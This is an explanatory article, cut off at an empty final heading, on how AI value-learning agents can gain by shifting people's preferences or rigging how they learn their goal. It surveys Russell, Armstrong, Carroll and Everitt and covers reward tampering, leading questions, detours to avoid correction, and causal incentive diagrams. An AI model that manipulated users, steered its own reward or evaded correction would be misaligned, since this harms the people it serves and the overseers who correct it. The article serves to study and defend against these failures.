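# When an AI That Learns Human Preferences Gains from Changing Them

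## Why a helpful agent might change what people want

A value-learning agent is an AI system that infers its goal from what people say, choose or approve, instead of getting a fixed goal from its designers. It is meant to serve people's preferences without anyone having to write them down. But the agent's actions can change those preferences. An agent that scores well when people get what they want can therefore raise its score either by giving them what they already want or by changing their preferences to something it can easily supply. AI safety researchers study this influence under several names, including feedback tampering, user tampering and induced preference shift, which are not all exact synonyms.

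### Agents, principals and rewards

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), includes people, robots, corporations and thermostats among his examples. Unlike an estate agent, an agent in this sense need not act on anyone's behalf. Economists call the party whose interests are at stake the principal. An employer, for example, is a principal who has to get an employee, the agent, to work for the employer's benefit. Likewise, an AI system's principal is the person or group whose preferences it should serve. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine differs from an employee in having no interests of its own.

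Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. An optimal policy has the highest total reward, averaged over the ways things might turn out. If the reward function leaves out something people care about, even an optimal policy may well harm it.

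A programmer can write the reward function for chess or Go in one line, because only winning counts. Medical treatment is harder, because patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all have a stake, and nobody knows all their preferences at the outset. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the worry about giving a machine the wrong goal back to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, who had seen a checkers program learn to play far better than the man who wrote it. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

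Value learning is the proposed way around this problem. In Russell's version, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour, including commands, requests, choices and even inaction. This uncertainty also lets the machine gain from correction, which a machine certain of its goal cannot do. It can learn something when a person reaches for the off switch, so under suitable assumptions it never does worse by letting them press it.

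A simpler form of value learning is already routine. Good reward functions are hard to design from scratch, so developers often train them from human feedback, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Commonly, people rate or compare the agent's outputs, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the agent tries to score highly on that model's predictions.

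An agent that aims to satisfy its principal's preferences can succeed by changing them, because they are part of the world it acts in. An agent playing Go has no such option, since no move changes how the game is scored. A closely related weakness is that some learning processes let the agent influence which goal it ends up learning. Russell lists the difficulty among the open problems of his own proposal, warning that a machine might subtly influence the environment and so gradually mould preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He adds that human societies are familiar with the problem, since culture and propaganda mould people's preferences to suit whoever holds power.

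### Russell's recommender

The best-known illustration comes from the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*. Social media platforms use algorithms to choose what each user sees, and these algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. One would expect such a system to learn the user's tastes and cater to them. Russell argues that it can do better by changing the tastes, so that the user becomes more predictable. A platform that can predict a user well can keep serving things the user will click on. And people with more extreme political views, Russell says, tend to be more predictable in their clicking. (He allows that there may be articles die-hard centrists are likely to click on, but finds it hard to picture them.)

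Suppose the system shows a woman with broad tastes ten items a day, and she clicks on three. If it shows her increasingly partisan material for a month, she clicks on only two a day during that month, but six a day from then on. The system loses thirty clicks over the month and makes them up in the next ten days. Changing her tastes therefore produces far more clicks over a year than catering to them, but fewer if the system counts only the first month.

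Trial and error over enough users will favour whatever sequence of items yields the most clicks, even if it does so partly by changing the users' tastes. This can happen without the system having any concept of politics or minds.

Such a policy can exist in this set-up if exposure changes tastes and the new tastes produce more clicks. Russell goes much further, writing that algorithms of this kind have already helped bring about a resurgence of fascism and might bring about the end of the European Union and NATO. The logic of the example cannot establish these claims about the effects of deployed systems. Russell is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism in many countries.

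Strictly speaking, a click-maximizer is not a value-learning agent, because its goal is fixed. Russell uses it to show what is wrong with fixed goals. Value learning alone does not solve the problem, because a system that aims to satisfy people has much the same incentive to change what they want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this incentive in general terms that do not depend on clicks, as one to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

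### Wants, ratings and beliefs

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The optimal policy is therefore to soothe her and support her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly content, although she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

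As told, this is a change in what Alice wants. Small alterations to the story turn it into something else.

Suppose she still wants to eat well and regrets the burgers, but the assistant has learned to ask for a rating right after complimenting her. Her ratings go up without any change in what she wants, and she would tell a friend the truth if asked the next day. Or suppose she orders a burger because the assistant tells her that her latest blood tests are normal. She cares about her health as much as before but has changed her mind about what it requires. If the news was false, correcting it would bring back her old choices.

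The difference affects how the system can be fixed. Better measurement helps when only the rating has gone wrong. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, suggest that the person who evaluates a language system's behaviour should perhaps not be the person who talks to it, since the evaluator would then not have been manipulated. But if Alice's wants have really changed, she is accurately reporting that she is satisfied, and a second rater would find no error to correct.

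Writers use the word "tampering" inconsistently. For Everitt and colleagues, feedback tampering means that the agent influences how its reward function is trained or updated, which it can do without affecting anyone's mind. In their example, an agent that should be learning whether to gather rocks or diamonds gets more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves "tampering" for deeper and longer-lasting manipulation, such as a change in someone's values. It calls the shallower kind "feedback gaming", in which the agent exploits a flaw in how users give reward without changing their standards. The paper concedes that the mathematics would allow either description of the same behaviour. It is simpler to classify the behaviour by what has changed, and to call it feedback tampering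 if the agent has changed what people report but not what they want.

Changing someone's beliefs is often innocent. Telling a person about a film she has never heard of will change what she clicks on without changing her taste in films. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use advertising to separate informing people from manipulating them. Informative advertising helps people get what they already want, while manipulative advertising is a mild case of what they call overriding a person's reward function. The extreme cases include propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery. But even true information can manipulate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and truthfully tells you about recent crashes.

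### What reward learning picks up

These distinctions are clear enough in stories about Alice but much less clear in a learning system's data, because what people do and say reflects far more than their preferences. *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that can interfere with their own feedback, cites a long line of psychological research going back to Tversky and Kahneman. This research suggests that other people can easily sway the preferences someone states, that stated preferences can differ considerably from those revealed by choices, and that the underlying preferences are also malleable.

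Methods that learn a reward function from behaviour generally assume that people have full information and choose roughly in line with their interests, with some random error. When this assumption fails, the methods misread the resulting behaviour as evidence of what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give several examples. A learner may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or flattery from a chatbot because they rate it highly. Someone who swears off doughnuts and then gives in appears to have wanted the doughnut all along, and a weak chess player appears to be trying to lose.

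For this reason they mostly avoid the word "preferences" and speak of a person's "cognitive state", which also includes beliefs, moods and appetites. Their working definition of a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method would extract from that person at that moment. They are not entirely happy with this definition, because under it a person's reward function can change even when her preferences haven't changed in any interesting sense, such as when she turns down a second breakfast because she has just eaten the first, or when she learns a new fact.

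Separating people's preferences from their biases would take an accurate model of human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that such a model cannot be learned from behaviour alone. Many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them produce exactly the same behaviour, and choosing the simplest combination does not reliably identify the right one. Extra assumptions are needed, and some of them are value judgements. For example, a designer could score the assistant by what Alice would say if her beliefs were correct, but then somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct.

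An agent that pursues a learned reward is therefore pursuing a mixture of Alice's preferences, mood and beliefs. If cheering her up would raise the reward as much as changing her tastes, the objective gives the agent no reason to favor either. A safeguard that detects only changes in preferences, narrowly understood, would miss attempts to alter her mood or misinform her.

### Incentive, effect and intention

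People who argue about recommenders often conflate the claims that a system would gain by changing its users, that it does change them, and that it changes them on purpose. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while another is false.

An incentive is a property of the training set-up. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define it informally: a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Causal diagrams give a formal test. A system with an incentive to change people's preferences may still never do so. It may have too little data to discover the strategy, or training may settle on a passable policy and never reach the best one. The system's outputs may also have little effect on people, in which case trying to influence them may lose more reward than it gains.

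A system can also influence people without having an incentive to. A language model that learns to imitate novels and web pages will pick up manipulative language because the text contains it, not because the model's objective rewards manipulation. Almost any system that deals with people will influence them somehow. An incentive to influence people is also not always a defect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. Such software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

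Intention is the hardest to pin down. In their sense, a system has intention if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about moral status and does not relieve designers of responsibility. The definition is meant to exclude accidents. A system that tries random actions during training may once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it seems wrong to say that it meant to. There is no accepted measure of intention, but one promising criterion is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

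Much the same criterion came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*. One commenter doubted that any deployed model has goals, and thought intention didn't matter if changing users is simply a good way to do well in training. Someone replied without using the word "intention", asking instead what best explains why training produced this model and not another. If extreme political content did not make users more predictable, would training have produced a recommender that shows less of it? The commenter guessed that it would not, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. If that is right, a recommender could have exactly the incentive Russell describes, and could also radicalize people, without that incentive being the reason for what it shows them.

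## When the agent can steer what it learns

Russell's recommender gets more clicks by changing people's tastes. A value-learning agent's goal depends on what it learns from people, so it can also try to raise its score by influencing what it learns, even if nobody's tastes change.

Suppose a household robot has to make one drink for its owner. Tea is worth 1 if she wants tea, coffee is worth 3 if she wants coffee, and the wrong drink is worth nothing. The robot considers both equally likely. Before it starts, it can ask her an honest question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading question, to which she always answers "coffee". Whether the robot gains from asking depends on how it scores the drink it makes.

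| The robot scores the drink by | Coffee without asking | Honest question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| its goal before asking | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| the goal her answer gives it | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| a settled fact about what she wants | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Before asking, the robot gives each drink half weight, so under those weights tea is worth 0.5 and coffee 1.5. If it asks an honest question, it will make tea half the time and average 1, so it does better by making coffee without asking, which is worth 1.5.

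If her answer defines the goal, regardless of what she actually wanted, an honest question leads to tea worth 1 or coffee worth 3, which averages 2. But the leading question always leads to coffee worth 3.

If her answer is only evidence about what she already wanted, the robot learns nothing from the leading question. Tea drinkers and coffee drinkers both answer "coffee", so the robot makes coffee either way and is right half the time. The honest question still yields 2, so the robot does better by asking that one.

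### Following present values, learning future ones

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the difficulty to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An agent that is learning values already has some, and they affect how willing it is to acquire others. Starting it with none doesn't help, because an agent without values has no reason to do anything, including learn. Most values also give an agent a reason to keep them, since it would stop pursuing them if it came to hold others instead. Armstrong uses the term "motivated value selection" for when an agent manipulates how it acquires values, so that its current values partly dictate its future ones.

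Armstrong's example, "Cake or Death", uses the same numbers as the tea and coffee case. An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first which is right. If it judges its later actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. A designer can cause this mistake with a tiny change to the formula, by using the probability that a set of values is correct given what the agent knows now instead of the probability in the world the agent will end up in.

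An article on the wiki Arbital describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants a parcel at home and 40% confident the user wants it at the office. The robot acts on its best guess, so its current goal is to deliver the parcel to the user's home. The user is having lunch at a restaurant on the way and would correct the robot if it were wrong. A correction might send the parcel to the office, and delivery there scores nothing under the current goal, so the robot will take a long detour to avoid the restaurant.

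The obvious fix is to let the agent judge its future actions by the values it will have when it takes them. Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner of this kind in 2011. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post explaining the design, shows why it needs this feature. A sandwich-delivery drone that doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work has no reason to find out unless it takes into account the values it will have once it knows.

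This removes the detour but makes the leading question attractive. In Armstrong's more sophisticated version of Cake or Death, the agent has worked out that anyone it asks will say "cake", but its values stay evenly split between cake and death until it asks. It therefore avoids asking, because asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while not asking allows three deaths, worth 1.5. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have given up some utility to have somebody confirm that cake is right.

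A capable agent has many ways to get the answer it wants without lying. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, or wait until they are tired. It could also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing a person in front of the train, though the two cases are formally similar, so an agent that generalizes from examples can pick the one that favours the answer it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the feedback channel and supply the answers itself. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes a quick test for such designs, which is to ask whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Even a system whose only job is to flag handwritten 9s can gain from pressing it if people supply the labels that update its goal.

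### Two conditions and an indifferent agent

Armstrong proposes two conditions for an agent free of these motives. It must judge its future actions by its future values, and it must be unable to push those values in a predictable direction. The second condition resembles a rule about evidence. Someone waiting for a test result can expect it to change her mind, but she can't expect it to make her more confident on average, because then she should be more confident already. Armstrong calls the version for values "conservation of expected ethics". The honest question satisfies this condition because it is equally likely to move the probability that coffee is the right goal from one half to 0 or to 1, so the average stays at one half. The leading question violates it because it always moves the probability to 1.

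Requiring the average to stay the same is still too weak. Suppose the robot will learn which drink is easy to make well only after it has decided whether to ask. If she wants the drink it makes, the robot scores 3 for the easy one and 1 for the hard one. Without asking, it will make the easy drink and be right half the time, for an expected score of 1.5. Suppose it also expects a reliable source to say that she wants whichever drink is hard. Hearing this would reduce its expected score to 1, so it avoids the source, even though the probability that she wants coffee is one half whether it listens or not.

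The probability that coffee is right *given that coffee is easy* does change, from one half to zero. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to require that, for every action a, fact h and candidate goal u, the expected probability that u is correct, given h and a, must equal its present probability given h. An agent that meets this condition cannot gain by refusing to learn about values, facts or mixtures of the two. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

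The paper's alternative is an "indifferent" agent, which makes no attempt to learn which values are correct. It pursues one goal until it receives a signal to switch to another, and the designer compensates it for the switch. If the old goal is u and the new goal is v, its score after the switch is

v − E(v) + E(u),

where E(v) is what the agent expects to achieve under the new goal, and E(u) what it would have expected under the old one if the signal had failed. (The signal passes through a random gate that blocks it extremely rarely, which gives "if the signal had failed" a definite meaning.) A robot set on coffee expects 3. If its owner switches it to tea, from which it expects 1, its new score is the tea score minus 1 plus 3. That again averages 3, so it gains nothing by blocking the switch or by bringing it about. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the switch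 and purely on v afterwards.

Indifference has drawbacks. The robot never asks what its owner wants, because it gains nothing from the answer. It might let its signal receiver decay, or build a helper without one. It will also sacrifice anything it is about to value for a small gain in what it values now. A robot making coffee would throw out the tea if that slightly improved the coffee, even if it knew that an order to make tea was coming. Armstrong notes that a designer could add a preference for learning, which would disturb the robot's indifference, but by an amount the designer could calculate.

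### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues generalized these ideas in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. They describe the learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize the reward given by whichever function it ends up with, so it is in the same position as the robot whose owner's answer defines the goal.

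A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy does not affect the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. This must hold from every point the agent might reach. If some policy does change the average, the process is *riggable*.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in. In symbols, there must be some fixed way of assigning goals to worlds such that

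P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history),

where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible. The agent can choose what evidence to collect, but its actions do not appear in the term that links worlds to goals.

Whether a process has either property depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the learning rule. In the paper's main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent it asks. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one tells it what both think, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

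In the remaining case, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Both careers are then equally likely whichever parent the agent asks, so the process is unriggable. For it to be uninfluenceable, the parents' answers would have to be evidence about a settled fact. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", her answer would mean that banking is the right career and his that medicine is, so no single assignment of goals to worlds fits both.

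Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced, which leaves room for manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would rule this out, because the swap changes the goal the agent will have if the coin lands heads.

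The paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. However, the goals in the matching process can be strange. For the child with independent parents, the construction makes the goal one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would answer "banker", and half of each reward when they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", those two worlds are equally likely and the average is the banker's reward, but the individual goals are not a plausible account of what parental advice means. An uninfluenceable process therefore prevents the agent from steering its goal but does not ensure that the goal is a good one.

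A riggable learning process can lead an agent to act in ways that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the robot can make coffee at once, or it can first ask a leading question, hear "coffee" and make the same coffee late. The delay lowers the score by 0.5 whichever drink the owner wants. Making coffee at once is therefore better if she wants coffee (3 against 2.5) and also if she wants tea (0 against −0.5). The rigging robot still asks, because asking makes coffee its official goal, for a score of 2.5, whereas if it doesn't ask, it remains undecided and scores only 1.5.

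Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent optimizing an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that the goals of any riggable process can be relabelled, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the optimal agent does. Not every rigging agent does it; the robot that faces no penalty for asking its leading question, for example, does not. But that depends on the particular payoffs, and a designer who doesn't yet know which goals the agent will learn can't count on them.

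### Pointing at a fact

To avoid all this, a designer needs the agent's goal to refer to something about people that nobody can write down in advance, and to keep referring to the same thing whatever the agent does. Abram Demski calls this the problem of finding stable pointers to value. "Whatever she says when asked" is an unstable pointer because the robot controls how it asks, while "what she wanted before the robot spoke" is stable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) places the problem under "robust delegation", which concerns how to hand a task to an agent, perhaps a more capable one, and have it keep serving the original purpose. The survey is about agents that are part of the world they act on. That world also includes the people whose values the pointer picks out, so the agent can influence them.

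The best-developed way of pointing at a settled fact is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a human and a robot who receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both of them do and on a parameter, written θ, that represents the human's preferences. At the start, the game draws θ and the initial state from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. From then on their actions change the state of the world, but θ is "static". As in Russell's version of value learning, the robot's aim stays the same and only its beliefs about θ change. (A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, the authors remark, without coming to want coffee itself.)

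In this game, the robot gains nothing by asking leading questions, because no answer can change θ. Honest questions help it learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach. The authors show that the human can benefit from acting less efficiently for a time to convey more about θ. Later work has made the games far larger, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400 possible settings of the reward parameters. This makes the robot's uncertainty more realistic, but the robot can still assume that the true goal never changes.

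*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls an agent of this type a direct learner. It shows that, under three assumptions, the only reason the agent can have to influence people's feedback is to make it more informative about what they want. The assumptions are that the feedback affects the world only through the agent, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that the reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself. The remaining incentive is mostly welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

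A direct learner also needs a correct model of how people's preferences produce their answers. The designer has to supply this model, because the learner never observes θ or the true reward and so can't learn it from its own data. The usual assumption, that people choose roughly in line with their interests, fails for someone who has just heard a leading question. The robot in the third row of the table ignores the useless answer only because its model accounts for the effect of leading questions. A robot that assumed every answer was accurate would treat the two questions the same, and after the leading one it would confidently make coffee for tea drinkers. A direct learner with a wrong model may also dismiss a correction it should accept.

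An Arbital article suggests that the robot could learn the user's preferences about its own conduct in the same way it learns preferences about parcels. If asked whether the robot should take detours to avoid being corrected, for example, the user would surely say no. This approach doesn't depend on settled facts about θ. The article describes it as less principled than a fixed, indirect definition of the goal, but easier to use in systems with limited memory and approximate reasoning. The robot would still depend on what the user approves of, which a persuasive robot can influence too.

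### When there is no settled fact, or the agent can change it

Treating answers as evidence assumes that there is a fact for them to be evidence of. The post *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts two questions. One is whether a teapot is drifting somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee let the goal stand. Nobody has searched for the teapot, but it is either there or not. People already know everything relevant about the match and only have to decide whether "won" means the official result or a win within the rules. The post argues that most procedures for learning human values are more like defining victory than searching for a teapot. It advises a designer who sees a flaw in the procedure to ask whether it is a good definition of human values,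 instead of assuming that a true answer exists and that the procedure only needs to get closer to it.

The robot's owner may well have had no preference between tea and coffee until the robot brought it up. In that case, even an honest question helps create the preference she reports, and "what she wanted before the robot spoke" doesn't refer to any actual preference.

Or she may have had a clear preference, which the robot can change. Suppose a week of free coffee turns every tea drinker into a coffee drinker. The robot no longer needs a leading question. It can give her the week of coffee, ask an entirely honest question, get a true answer and collect 3. If its goal is to satisfy whatever she wants when she drinks, its actions help to determine what that goal will be, so the learning process is riggable after all. If its goal is what she wanted at the start, nothing it does can alter that,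 but then it has to keep making tea for someone who now prefers coffee. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning do not say which of these facts about her is the right one to serve. (Later sections take up that choice, and also path-specific objectives, which don't count gains made by way of a change in her preferences.)

The original assistance game leaves out this possibility, since none of the robot's actions affects θ. A robot that planned with this model would never try to change her tastes, because it would assume it couldn't. It could still change them by accident, and would then take her new liking for coffee as a sign that she had wanted coffee all along. In Carroll and colleagues' story of Alice, such an assistant would conclude from her contentment that she never really wanted to eat well.

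Recent theory only partly relaxes the assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preferences differ from one round to the next, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. For this case, they give efficient learning algorithms for both players whose average reward, over many rounds, approaches at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The proof concerns an adversary who picks each new preference to make assistance as hard as possible, and a person slowly acquiring a taste for coffee is surely easier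 to assist. But the guarantees don't cover cases where the assistant's own behaviour affects what people want.

### Learning what the person would have said

Another way to stop an agent from influencing its goal is to define the goal by what would have happened if the agent had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, but one told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. A third option is to tell the agent to maximize what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put whatever it likes in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

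The construction works for any learning process, riggable or not. The designer picks a default policy, such as doing nothing or asking one neutral question. For each way the world might be, the agent works out what history the default would have produced and which goal the original process would have learned from it. That goal counts as the correct one for that world, whatever the agent actually does. The tea and coffee robot would serve the drink its owner would have chosen if asked a neutral question, so asking a leading question would again waste time.

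Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 points if its career is banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if its career is doctor. Each is one step away, and the agent loses 0.1 points every turn. The father is also one step away, and the mother is two. A standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent names. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so its correct goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learn by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up.

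When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The standard agent first walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew, which lowered its score by 0.4. It had learned through practice to ask a pointless question, as in the delayed coffee example.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent asked neither and took the money while its goal was still undecided. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When every combination of answers was equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected score was 5.2, but it averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the agent that walked farther to ask her averaged 5.0.

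The experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these strategies, at least in a tiny world. The experiments are weaker evidence for the remedy. Both agents' scores depended on what the mother would say, and the counterfactual agent's default policy was to ask her, so it was bound to do well. If the father had been the better judge, the same agent would have kept pursuing the wrong career.

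Outside a grid, the agent has to estimate an answer that nobody ever gave. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, it can learn to do this if people's feedback comes from stable causes that work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. The designer then doesn't have to specify how what people want produces their answers, as direct learning requires. However, the computation can take a lot of compute, and the default policy must barely influence people. A default in which the agent never existed meets that requirement, but it becomes harder to reason about the longer the agent is in use, since after ten years with a household robot, we could mostly only guess what its owner would have wanted without it.

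*Value learners & wireheading* describes a related but less demanding approach, in which the agent plans with a model of the world that omits its influence on how people update its goal. The model doesn't have to be accurate. The post concedes that this is a strange sort of doublethink, since the agent judges its actions while ignoring effects it would otherwise expect.

A counterfactual learner can also ignore real corrections. Suppose the robot notices that coffee upsets its owner's heart rhythm and tells her, and she asks it never to make coffee again. Without the robot, she would not have found out and would have kept asking for coffee. The robot follows the requests she would have made without it, so it keeps making coffee.

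Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. An uninfluenceable process must therefore be specified correctly in advance, including definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can apply. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a compromise in which the agent plans as if its current learning process will stay in place, so it has no reason to prevent people from replacing it. If the process starts to cause trouble, people can replace it with one that keeps the current goal until they change it.

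## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

A small table listed every outcome for the tea and coffee robot, so it was easy to see what the robot gained from a leading question. Nobody has such a table for a real recommender, but its designers usually know what the system observes, what it chooses and what earns it reward. With little more than that, they can use a causal influence diagram to look for unwanted incentives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) gave the method its standard form in *Agent Incentives*. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a well-trained machine learning system will do.

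### Two posts and four numbers

In a causal influence diagram, squares (decision nodes) stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds (utility nodes) for its score, and circles (chance nodes) for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinion. Arrows connect the nodes and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second.

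A minimal diagram of a recommender has three arrows: from the post to the user's opinion, from her opinion to her clicks, and from the post directly to her clicks, since some posts get more clicks than others regardless of her opinion. The diagram contains no numbers. To turn it into a model, we need a rule for each circle and diamond that determines its value from the nodes that point to it and a random factor for whatever the diagram leaves out. The decision has no rule until the agent adopts a policy.

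Suppose the clicks are as follows:

| | Calm post | Polarizing post |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 5 | 4 |
| Polarized user | 2 | 9 |

The user starts out calm. A calm post leaves her that way, and a polarizing post polarizes her before she clicks on anything. The agent can therefore get 5 clicks with the calm post or 9 with the polarizing one, so it shows the polarizing post.

The agent may be gaining from the change in her opinion, or she may like that post better. Comparing 5 with 9 can't distinguish these, because switching posts changes both the post she sees and her opinion. In a causal model, an intervention overrides one variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules alone. We can separate the two effects with a nested counterfactual, which puts one intervention inside another. The inner intervention gives the opinion she would have had after the calm post. The outer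 one sets her opinion to that value while the agent still shows the polarizing post. She stays calm, and the post earns 4.

Write X(d) for the value a variable X would have if the agent made decision d, and U[X(d)] for the score the agent's actual policy would then get if only X took that value. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the agent may face a situation in which some alternative decision d gives

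E(U[X(d)]) ≠ E(U).

Here X is her opinion, d is the calm post, and the two sides are 4 and 9, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Suppose the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the user's opinion and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, the agent has an incentive to influence her opinion. In the example, a user who stays calm gives the calm post 5 clicks and the polarizing post 4, so switching only the second copy from calm to polarizing loses a click. Switching the first copy as well raises the total from 4 to 9. The polarizing post therefore gets 4 more clicks than the calm one, entirely because it changes her opinion.

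Because the definition uses "not equal" rather than "greater", an instrumental control incentive can be an incentive to leave someone exactly as she is. Suppose a polarized user would give the calm post 2 clicks and the polarizing post 3. The agent would then show the calm post for 5 clicks, and the user would stay calm. The agent would still have an instrumental control incentive on her opinion, because polarizing her would have cut the clicks on the calm post to 2. The broader influence incentive, discussed in the next section, instead depends on whether optimal policies make preferences develop differently from how they would if the agent did nothing.

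### What the agent would like to control

The instrumental control incentive is easy to confuse with an older concept, value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could score more by setting it freely. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues treated this as the relevant incentive and called it an intervention incentive. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that it includes events the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning immediately, even if no move could make that happen. Likewise, a recommender might score more if its user had held different opinions before it showed her anything. Those original opinions can have positive value of control, but the recommender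 cannot have an instrumental control incentive on them because it cannot affect them.

The two-post example shows the opposite case, in which the value of control is zero because the agent already has the influence it needs. The agent already gets 9 clicks, the most the table offers, so free control of her opinion would add nothing. If the polarizing post changed her opinion only half the time, the agent would average 6.5 clicks, and free control would be worth the missing 2.5.

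### The path test

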